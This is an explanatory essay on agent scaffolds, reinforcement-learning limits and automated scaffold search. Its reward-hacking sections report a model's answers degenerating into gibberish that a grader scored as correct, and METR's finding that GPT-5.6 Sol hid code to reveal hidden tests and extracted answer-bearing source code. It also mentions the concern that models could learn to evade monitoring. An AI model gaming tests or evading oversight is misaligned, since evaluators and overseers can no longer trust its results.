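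The new version has just two tools, one for shell commands and one for database queries. Claude reads the files that describe the data and works out the rest. With Opus 4.5 in both versions, the average time fell from 275 to 77 seconds and the average number of steps from 12 to 7. The old agent answered four of five test questions correctly, and the new one answered all five.

One extra correct answer is weak evidence of higher accuracy. Vercel also didn't test an older model in both versions, so we don't know whether the old tools had ever helped. The company thinks the simple version worked only because the files were already clear and well organised. Some of the knowledge engineers had put into the tools was also in the documentation, where the model could use it as needed.

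Anthropic responds to this problem by making scaffolds easy to replace. Its Managed Agents service separates the log of events, the loop that calls the model, and the sandbox where code runs. The loop uses the same interface for every sandbox or tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text. Because the complete log is stored outside the loop, a new loop can continue from where a failed one stopped, or manage the context differently. Anthropic expects models to keep needing stored information and somewhere to run code, but it doesn't try to predict the best way to use either.

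### Training across many scaffolds

Developers could also try to make the model less dependent on one scaffold. Let $R(\theta, H)$ be the average reward that a model with weights $\theta$ earns in scaffold $H$. Ordinary end-to-end training looks for weights that maximise $R(\theta, H_0)$ in a single scaffold $H_0$. Training across scaffolds instead draws $H$ from a collection $D$ and maximises the average:

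$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{H \sim D}\left[R(\theta, H)\right]$$

If the editing tool is called `apply_patch` in one attempt and `edit_file` in the next, and takes different arguments each time, the model can't rely on memorising one format and has to read the tool's description. But it also gets less practice with any particular scaffold.

In a related effort, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nex-N1*, trained agentic models using a unified system for constructing environments on a large scale. Variety in the environments isn't enough by itself, because a thousand different repositories with the same editing tool still teach only one edit format. To find out whether a model has learned to handle new scaffolds, researchers have to keep at least one out of training. If training raises the score from 20% to 40% in the familiar scaffolds but only from 20% to 30% in the new one, half of the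 gain has transferred. (These numbers are invented.)

OpenAI's advice suggests that a model's skill with one set of tools carries over only partly to others. Its Codex models can reliably use dedicated file-reading tools that resemble terminal commands, but OpenAI says semantic search and other custom tools need more tuning.

Liu and Han found more encouraging results on the easier tasks, where the models they tested, including ones from DeepSeek and Qwen, did about as well on average in Claude Code as in *mini-swe-agent*. Models can evidently do well in another company's scaffold. This might be because their skills transfer, or because their developers trained them in similar scaffolds.

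## Where does end-to-end training fall short?

Training a model across many scaffolds might make it depend less on any one of them, but the model would still learn from the same kind of reward. That reward contains little information about a long piece of work, and for many tasks nobody knows how to compute it properly. Another limit is that training usually stops when the developer releases the model.

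### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information per rollout, however long the rollout is. It gives a full bit only if the model had an even chance of success. For a success rate $p$, the expected information is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

At $p = 0.01$ this is only 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain anyway.

Low success rates are common on long tasks. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) notes that early mistakes can accumulate on such tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake finishes a 460-step task about 1% of the time.

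Suppose a developer uses GRPO with groups of eight attempts to train an agent that succeeds 1% of the time. GRPO compares the attempts within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight fail. The chance of that is $0.99^8$, or about 92%, so it takes about 13 groups on average, or just over 100 attempts, to get one group that contains a success. At a 50% success rate, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures.

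In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the initial training on text. He estimates that for most of pre-training, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward, and Ord guesses that an agent working at the limit of its ability writes about a million. At that length, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same amount of computation.

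Ord admits that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that one bit of information about success can be worth more than the exact wording of a careless forum comment. His main worry is breadth, because he expects reinforcement learning to improve mostly what developers choose to train, whereas pre-training improved models at thousands of things their developers weren't thinking about.

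A few bits can still change a model's behavior substantially if the model already has the skills it needs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies and the trained model used only one of them, a choice that takes less than two bits to specify.

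About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's attempts at the same question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model uses in 5% of its attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

The same experiments partly support Ord's worry about breadth. Training on mathematics reliably improved mathematics, but on many other tasks the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma moved in opposite directions after training on the same problems. Training also often raised the success rate of a single attempt while lowering the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, which would hurt a scaffold that samples many attempts and picks one. But both measures rose on BoxNet, a planning task where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded. Its single-attempt success rate went from 3.8% to 9.9%,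 and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts went from 34% to 51%.

### What more compute buys

The strongest reply to Ord is that reinforcement learning has scaled predictably so far. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor hours on the question. They found that the pass rate $R$ follows an S-shaped curve in the training compute $C$:

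$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how steep the curve is. With $B = 2$, close to the paper's estimate for its best method, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times, so further doublings add very little.

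"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fitted a curve of performance against compute to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a small model's run, and the curve correctly predicted the result at 100,000. The ceiling, where performance levels off, depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and leaving out groups of attempts that all received the same reward also raised it. A plateau may therefore result from a particular training method. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one's performance with a sixth of the training compute, so general model quality and reinforcement learning strengthen each other.

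These experiments used mathematics and some code, with no tools or repeated interaction, and Khatri and colleagues leave agentic training to future work. Cheng and colleagues tested the predictions more widely by extending their runs to nearly twice the compute used to fit the curves. The curves predicted mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores less reliably.

Returns from reinforcement learning can be predictable but poor. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's benchmark data, that matching the gain from 100 times more compute when the model answers takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He thinks the rapid gains so far were possible because developers started from a very low base. If he is right, scaffolds that use more compute while the agent works should become more attractive. Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the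 inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that the data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited.

### Which steps deserved the reward?

A rollout's success doesn't show which steps helped, so training reinforces its wrong turns too. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that learning this way is like "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would instead review the solution and work out which parts went well. Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible", but said what came before it was much worse.

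Much of this noise averages out. Suppose an agent needlessly lists a folder twice in half of its successes and half of its failures. In one group of eight attempts, this habit may by chance appear mostly in the successes, so training strengthens it. Over thousands of groups, these accidents roughly cancel, while steps that raise the success rate keep getting reinforced. But longer rollouts contain more irrelevant steps, so the averaging takes more attempts.

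Attempts at long tasks are expensive. In one of Anthropic's experiments with long-running agents, a run of about four hours cost $124, or about $31 an hour. At that rate, a day-long rollout costs about $740 and a group of eight about $6,000. If 1% of rollouts succeed, a developer would spend about $77,000 on average for each group that contains a success. Five million day-long rollouts, roughly the number of attempts DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, would cost about $4 billion. Model developers pay less than these customer prices, but probably not enough less to make that many day-long rollouts cheap.

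End-to-end training is also slow when each rollout takes a long time. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, which would take 28 years if each step had to wait a day for its rollouts. Developers can use fewer steps with more rollouts in each, as Cheng and colleagues did with 200 steps. They can also let rollouts continue while the model's weights change, which Khatri and colleagues found reduces idle time without lowering the performance that training can eventually reach.

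A reward for each step would help with both problems. For software, a program could count how many tests pass after each edit. In most other work, an unfinished solution is hard to judge automatically, and Karpathy says this is why step-level rewards haven't replaced outcome rewards. Developers often use a language model as the judge, but the model being trained can learn to fool it.

### Getting a weak model to its first success

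Developers can also raise the success rate before or during training, most simply with a curriculum that gives the model tasks of suitable difficulty. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, and this raised the model's performance ceiling. A curriculum can also start with short tasks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the permitted number of interactions to the agent's competence instead of always allowing the maximum.

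*PATS* (Shi, Ma et al., 2026) keeps the tasks the same and gives the model temporary written tips. After each round, the system compares the successful and failed attempts and updates the tips. It adds concrete ones while the model rarely succeeds, revises them as the remaining mistakes change, and removes redundant ones once the model succeeds reliably. The tips shouldn't be too complete, because attempts that all follow the same instructions differ little, which leaves the model little to learn from.

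The model trains with the tips but is tested without them. On ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (simulated online shopping), this method beat ordinary GRPO by up to 18.6 percentage points with models of the same size. The tips are a scaffold in the usual sense, but what the model learns from them stays in its weights.

In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use much smaller networks, called scouts, for the early exploration. A scout learns a game such as Sudoku by playing it many times, which takes far less compute than having a language model generate text for every move. A program then converts the scout's best games into text, and the language model learns to imitate them before training further with reinforcement learning. On Sudoku, the language model's score rose from 0 to 0.29 after imitation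 and to 0.97 after reinforcement learning.

Across six kinds of games and puzzles, a model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 0.86, compared with 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the method used about 60% fewer processor hours. The comparison with Gemini isn't very informative, because only the small model had trained on these games. The method also needs a fast simulator and a short list of possible moves, so it doesn't work for tasks like negotiating a contract.

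### Tasks without an answer key

When no program can judge a piece of work, developers often have a language model grade it against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Training against such a grader can fail badly. Karpathy described a case in which a model's maths scores suddenly became perfect. Its answers started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which was new to the grader and which it rated as certainly correct. He thinks one can train against a model grader for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

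The developers could teach the grader that "dhdhdhdh" is wrong, but a grader with billions of parameters probably has other weaknesses, and training will tend to find them.

Model graders can also simply be too lenient. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran found that agents praised their own mediocre work, so he gave the grading to a separate agent. At first, that agent found real problems but then talked itself into approving the work anyway. He needed several rounds of comparing its judgements with his own before he found its grading reasonable.

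For website design, Rajasekaran wrote criteria for overall quality, originality, craft and functionality. The criteria improved the results, but their wording also affected the style, and the phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs toward a similar look. He regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, although the grader's scores generally rose over the run.

Rajasekaran used the grader while the agent worked and didn't train on its scores. A scaffold like this produces 5 to 15 versions of a design, while a large training run can produce millions of attempts, so the scaffold gives the agent far fewer chances to exploit the grader's weaknesses. The same imperfect grader may therefore be good enough for a scaffold but unsafe as a reward. A program can check some parts of open-ended work, such as whether a website's buttons work or a report's links lead to real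 pages, but training for overall quality can only be as good as the judgement behind the reward.

### Reward hacking

Agents can also exploit the programs that check their results. If an agent finds the hidden tests and writes code that passes only those, a pass-or-fail reward gives it the same score as an honest solution. Sparse rewards make this worse, because when honest attempts at a task almost always fail, the one attempt that cheats may be the only success in its group. GRPO gives a rare success extra weight, so training strongly reinforces the cheating.

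METR (2026) ran into the consequences when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, and the result depends heavily on how one counts those attempts:

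| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under that rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The rule underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. Other benchmark scores led METR to believe that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, which makes the 270-hour estimate implausible.

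These results don't prove that reinforcement learning taught Sol to cheat. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the scaffold also affect how often a model cheats.

Developers can repair the tests, penalise the cheating they detect, and keep the answers out of the agent's reach. The last is scaffold work and doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Penalties also reward cheating that escapes detection. METR says it could become more concerned if future models cheated much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring.

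### Working and learning after release

A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so an agent relies on memory files to retain what it learns on the job. Anthropic notes in its introduction to *The components of agent memory* that an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Anthropic uses a process it calls "dreaming" to organise this memory and correct mistakes in it.

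Agents also use files to keep track of very long tasks. Rajasekaran's scaffold for building whole applications used three agents that communicated through files. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a detailed specification. A generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to look for faults. Before each feature, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. They agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor of a game maker.

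Rajasekaran asked this scaffold and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build the game maker. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the scaffold took 6 hours and cost $200, according to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*. The single agent's game didn't respond to any input. The scaffold's game was playable, although a wall blocked the way in one level. This is one example, judged by the person who built the scaffold, and the scaffold cost about 22 times as much. Rajasekaran didn't report how a single agent performs with the same budget.

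Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the scaffold. Cutting most of it at once made the results worse, so he removed one part at a time. With the newer Opus 4.6, he no longer had to divide the work into separate features, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours. In the $124 run, this version built a music-production program. The planner and the evaluator still helped. Without the planner, the generator started building straight away and produced fewer features. The evaluator found that the music program's record button lit up but didn't record anything. Rajasekaran concluded that the evaluator was worth its cost only for tasks beyond what the model could do reliably alone, and the new model could do more alone.

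A memory file can record that a client wants invoices in euros, but a skill that takes thousands of attempts to learn is hard to write down. The agent also has to find and read the right file each time. Developers could keep training the weights after release instead, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on one kind of task sometimes made a model worse at others. An agent trained on a company's accounts might therefore become worse at programming.

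### Cost or principle?

Sparse rewards and credit assignment are mostly problems of insufficient compute rather than deeper limits of end-to-end training, because more attempts produce more successes and average out the noise. *Elastic Horizon* cites a 2023 finding by Hilton and colleagues that longer tasks change the coefficient of the scaling law but not its exponent. If a task ten times as long needs ten times the compute to reach a given level of performance, it also needs about ten times as much at higher levels. Hilton and colleagues didn't study language models, so this may not hold for agents.

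Horizons have kept growing despite the sparse signal. Ord's example in October 2025 was OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 1.5 hours. Eight months later, Sol reached 11.3 hours under METR's strict rule, on a somewhat different set of tasks. It isn't public how much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, but the sparse signal evidently hadn't stopped progress at tasks of a few hours. Costs could still stop it at tasks of weeks or months if developers have to train on whole tasks of that length.

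More compute doesn't fix a bad reward and can make the problem worse, because a longer search finds more of the grader's mistakes. Better tests and graders reduce the damage, but someone has to work out what good work looks like to build them. This is the most fundamental limit, and it also applies to scaffolds that use a faulty test to select results, as the reproduction tests in *Agentless* showed.

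The lack of learning after release is partly a choice, since developers could update the weights more often if doing so were safe and cheap. Even then, an agent would need a way to take in new information between updates.

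## Can automated search over scaffolds do the work of weight training?

An outcome reward contains at most one bit, but a failed rollout also leaves a trace, a long record of the model's reasoning, tool calls and error messages. An engineer who reads the trace can often see what to change. Several research teams now have a language model read traces and rewrite the scaffold, while the weights stay fixed.

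Nearly all of these systems use the same loop. A model proposes a change to the prompt or the scaffold's code, the changed agent runs on a set of tasks, the model reads the traces, and the system keeps versions that score higher. Training raises $B(M, H)$ by changing $M$, while this search changes $H$. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) calls the process self-evolution and reserves "self-improvement" for gains established by comparison.

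### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, apply the loop to the prompts of a compound system, such as a DSPy program. GEPA starts with a pool containing only the original system and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a version from the pool, and pick one module whose prompt to revise.
2. Run the system on a few training tasks and collect the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors.
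3. Show all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the same few tasks again. If the score has improved, add the new version to the pool and score it on a separate set of selection tasks.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the selection tasks.

One of the test systems answers questions that require two searches. Its original prompt for the second search only told the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first result. GEPA's much longer version tells the model not to paraphrase the question. It also tells the model that if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

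In step 1, always picking the version with the best average tends to get the search stuck. GEPA instead picks from a Pareto front, made up of the versions that score highest on at least one selection task, minus any that another version matches or beats on every task. Suppose version A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, version B solves only task 4, and version C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A solves both of C's tasks and one more. It then picks in proportion to the number of tasks each version leads on, so it picks A three times out of four and B once. B has a poor average, but its prompt may contain a lesson that A's lacks. On four benchmarks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the version with the best average.

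Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Both worked on the same systems with the small open model Qwen3 8B, and GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per benchmark:

| Benchmark | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
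| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (delegating without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO. GEPA used most of its rollouts to choose between versions, and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results.

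GRPO did surprisingly badly, though, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench. It may have needed better settings or many more rollouts; R1-Zero's training used more than 200 times as many. The main comparison also trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA), although Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when they trained all the weights. The experiment is good evidence that reading traces improves an agent more per rollout than GRPO does when rollouts are scarce, but it can't show which method would do better with many more rollouts.

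### Searching over whole scaffolds

A prompt is only one part of a scaffold. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a "meta agent" write entire agents as Python code. They gave it a framework of fewer than 100 lines and an archive of known designs, such as chain-of-thought prompting and Self-Refine. In each round, the meta agent described a new idea, wrote the code, checked twice that the design was novel and tested it. The result went into the archive for later rounds to build on.

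For small grid puzzles from the ARC benchmark, the meta agent, running on GPT-4, designed agents that ran on GPT-3.5. After 25 rounds, the best agent refined its answers using feedback from simulated experts, an idea developed over several rounds. The designed agents beat hand-made ones by 13.6 points on a reading comprehension benchmark and 14.4 points on a mathematics benchmark. Much of this scaffolding gives a model more chances to reconsider its answer, so a model trained to reason might benefit much less.

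Two years later, coding agents were good enough to redesign scaffolds. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent could freely search files containing the code, scores and traces of every earlier scaffold. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tried about 60 scaffolds in a few hours.

The coding agent produced much better scaffolds when it could read the traces. On a classification task where the agent learns from labelled examples, the median scaffold scored 34.6% when the coding agent saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also got summaries, and 50.0% when it could read the traces. In another run, two changes each lowered the score. The coding agent identified that both combined a structural fix with a rewritten prompt, named the prompt as the likely cause, and tested the structural fixes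 on their own.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with a scaffold whose only tool was a shell. One agent condensed the traces into reports, and another edited the scaffold, including its tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps). The editor had to predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. The system tested these predictions in the next round and reverted edits that hadn't worked. About 34% of the predicted fixes came true, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. Only 12% of the predicted breakages came true, compared with 5.6% for random guesses.

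After ten rounds and about 32 hours, GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, above the 71.9% it reached in Codex. Adding only the evolved memory, which held 12 lessons, to the original scaffold gave 75.3%. Adding only the evolved system prompt gave 67.4%, slightly less than the original scaffold, but the difference is only about two of the 89 tasks.

### Do the gains carry over?

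Lin and colleagues evolved their scaffold on the same 89 tasks they used for the final score, and they kept the best of ten versions. Picking the best of ten would appear to raise the score even if none of the edits had any effect. If the scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten would on average be about three points too high.

On SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, the evolved scaffold scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%, a difference of two issues out of 500, though the evolved scaffold used 12% fewer tokens. The gains were larger with other models on Terminal-Bench 2, where it raised the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus by 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 5.1. Because these tests used the original 89 tasks, they show that the scaffold helps other models but don't show whether it helps with other kinds of tasks.

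The evidence from Meta-Harness is stronger in some areas than others. Its classification scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed one. For olympiad mathematics, Lee and colleagues evolved a method for looking up similar solved problems, using one model for the search. The method then raised the scores of four other models by 1.6 to 8.7 points, but ordinary keyword search provided most of that benefit. The evolved method beat keyword search by only 1.3 points on average. On Terminal-Bench 2, the team again searched and scored on the same tasks. With Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold scored 1.7 points higher than the better of the two they started from, a difference of between one and two tasks.

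Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether trying each task several times would produce the same gains. They ran Lin and colleagues' method on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models and allowed every method the equivalent of five attempts per task. When no method had access to the test results, the original scaffold averaged 68.2% and the evolved one 67.4%. The original scaffold averaged 72.3% when the model made five attempts and picked one. With test results available, evolution raised the average from 67.6% to 69.7%, while repeated attempts reached 82.0%.

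The 82.0% is a somewhat unfair standard because repeated sampling used each task's own tests to pick out a correct attempt, which isn't possible when the right answer is unknown. It also needs five attempts per task, whereas an evolved scaffold can be reused with one. And Wang and colleagues ran a reduced version of the method, with half the rounds and fewer rollouts per task. Still, a two-point gain is small, especially on the same tasks used in the search.

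They found much larger gains in games, where the rules are unfamiliar and the agent gets detailed feedback. Compared with repeated refinement in a fixed scaffold, adapting the scaffold to each game improved results by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on another set of games, both in relative terms. A scaffold adapted to one game is more like a set of notes on that game than a better general design.

A benchmark from August 2026 keeps the practice and test tasks apart. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, gave nine models up to 48 hours to improve a bare loop, using 160 tasks, and then tested the results on 448 others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the tasks in every case, so only the scaffold changed:

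| Scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Evolved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people (one per domain) | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best automatic scaffold gained 16.6 points and came close to the human-built ones. About 13 of those points came from search tasks, and the original loop had no web-search tool. Sol built one, along with a program that strips clutter from web pages. These additions were useful, but any engineer would have started with them. In office work, where the original loop had no such obvious gap, Sol gained only 3.2 points. On general tasks, it beat the human-built scaffold by only two tasks out of 64, in a single run.

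Huang and colleagues also chose the tasks because they were sensitive to the scaffold, so gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. Most models found their best ideas early and then often made the scaffold worse.

### How does search compare with training?

Scaffold search needs much less data than weight training. A few hundred tasks are enough to start, whereas training typically takes tens of thousands of rollouts or more. But extra data seems to help scaffold search less. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) found that giving existing search methods more tasks didn't consistently produce better scaffolds. One possible reason is that in scaffold search a model has to turn everything it reads into a handful of edits, while training can make tiny adjustments to billions of weights.

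Search also costs less in computing than weight training, though using a strong model to do the reading is expensive. Sol's run on Evo-Bench cost more than $500, not counting the agent's own work on the tasks, while GLM-5.2 reached 43.5 overall for under $40. Search also works on models whose weights are not public. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 12.2 points. Prompts it had written for Qwen3 8B still raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, whereas Qwen's trained weights could not be copied into GPT-4.1 Mini.

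Training can be cheaper in the long run because it doesn't have to lengthen the prompt. Suppose an evolved scaffold adds 2,000 tokens of advice to each of 50 steps, at $1 per million tokens. That adds 10 cents per task, or $100 for a thousand tasks and $100,000 for a million. These figures are invented, and discounts for recently processed text would reduce the cost. Lin and colleagues' scaffold saved tokens on SWE-bench Verified, but one that added a written playbook to the prompt used 29% more than the original.

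People can read an evolved scaffold, which is an advantage over changed weights. Lee and colleagues point out that hard-coded answers are easy to spot in code, and they searched their own code for text copied from the benchmark. Subtler overfitting is harder to judge. One of the 12 lessons in Lin and colleagues' evolved memory is about checking work the way the benchmark's evaluator does, which could be good engineering or overfitting to that benchmark.

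Readable text can also have effects that are hard to predict. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts, it added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a maths prompt. GPT-5 Mini's score on the AIME fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

How much search can achieve depends on what the model lacks. If it lacks information, a prompt can supply a lot. GPT-4o's code for a new type of AMD chip used 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity on average, and a single prompt from GEPA raised this to 26.9%, measured on the same tasks used in GEPA's search. If the model lacks a skill, instructions probably help less. The AIME was the only benchmark where GRPO beat GEPA, by six points, but that is only about two of the 30 problems.

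### Combining the two

Prompts and weights can also improve each other. The BetterTogether method, described in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024), first optimises a program's prompts, then fine-tunes the model on successful runs with those prompts, and finally optimises the prompts again to correct any mismatch with the new weights. Better prompts produce more successful runs to learn from, which eases the shortage of early successes that slows reinforcement learning.

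Bo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, optimize prompts and weights at the same time. They use two neural networks that share their lower layers, one to generate prompts and the other to generate weights.

*SIA* (2026) compares changing the scaffold alone with changing both the scaffold and the weights. Changing both worked better on all three tasks: classifying legal cases, speeding up code for graphics processors and removing noise from genetic data. This suggests that training can add gains beyond those from scaffold search, although updating the weights takes extra computation.

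In most of these systems, a large model designs scaffolds for a smaller one. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) instead trains a single model with 8 billion parameters both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold. After this training, the model did about as well as Meta-Harness on the same classification task, without a large model like Claude to design its scaffold.

### A win for scaffolding or for the bitter lesson?

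Hu and colleagues cite Sutton and expect learned agent designs to replace hand-made ones, just as learned features replaced hand-made ones in computer vision. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument about their own results. On this view, agents will still use scaffolds, but without the knowledge that engineers now build into them. This fits Sutton's essay well, since he recommends search as much as learning and never claimed that the results had to be stored in weights.

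Engineers still do much of the design, however. Lin and colleagues chose the seven types of component their system could edit, and wrote rules that kept it from disabling the tests or switching to a stronger model. The agents in Evo-Bench worked inside a fixed scaffold modelled on Claude Code, with prepared instructions for analysing traces. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that much of this machinery may be unnecessary on ordinary terminal tasks, because it is better to use the computation to try each task several times, which is also a form of search and relies on even less human knowledge.

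Scaffold search also makes it harder to tell whether an agent's progress comes from its scaffold or from better models. The nine models in Evo-Bench all started from the same loop and designed scaffolds for the same DeepSeek model, yet the overall scores ranged from 35.9 with Gemma 4 31B as the designer to 46.3 with Sol. That ten-point difference came from differences between the models that wrote the scaffolds, but it would count as a scaffold effect in a table of results because $M$ was the same throughout. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough to carry it out.

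## How much can a model gain after its release, and what does that mean for forecasts?

A released model can become more useful without any change to its weights if engineers or automated search improve its scaffold. AI forecasters therefore need some idea of a new model's scaffolding overhang, meaning the extra capability it could show with a better scaffold.

### Counting the gain in training compute

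A ten-point gain on a maths test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a web-browsing test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore converted such gains into training compute. The method is to take a model trained with compute $C$, add an improvement such as a tool or a scaffold, and measure the new score. The next step is to estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

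One of their cases is a verifier, a model that rates many candidate solutions to a maths problem so that the system can submit the best one. A verifier trained on human checks of every reasoning step scored about 8 points higher than one trained only on final answers. With the simpler verifier, a model that had about 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72% instead of 52%. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the better verifier provides 8/20 of that improvement, and its compute-equivalent gain is

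$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The survey's main figure for agents comes from LATS, which searches a tree of possible actions and explores the promising ones further. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS made up to 80 model calls instead of one, because it tried five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option.

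A second estimate for LATS, on questions that need several documents, was about 400. It assumes that ten times more compute raises scores on that benchmark by 15 points, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the gap had been 20 points, the same calculation would give about 90. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain.

The measure also doesn't suit agents well. A bare language model of any size can't browse the web or run code, so many agentic tasks have no meaningful $C'$. LATS is the only scaffolding entry in the survey's summary table with a number. Many of the other techniques change the weights. Toolformer, for example, had a gain of more than 20 on some benchmarks and none on translation, but its developers had fine-tuned it to use tools. The survey's range of 5 to 20 and above therefore doesn't estimate what scaffolds alone can add.

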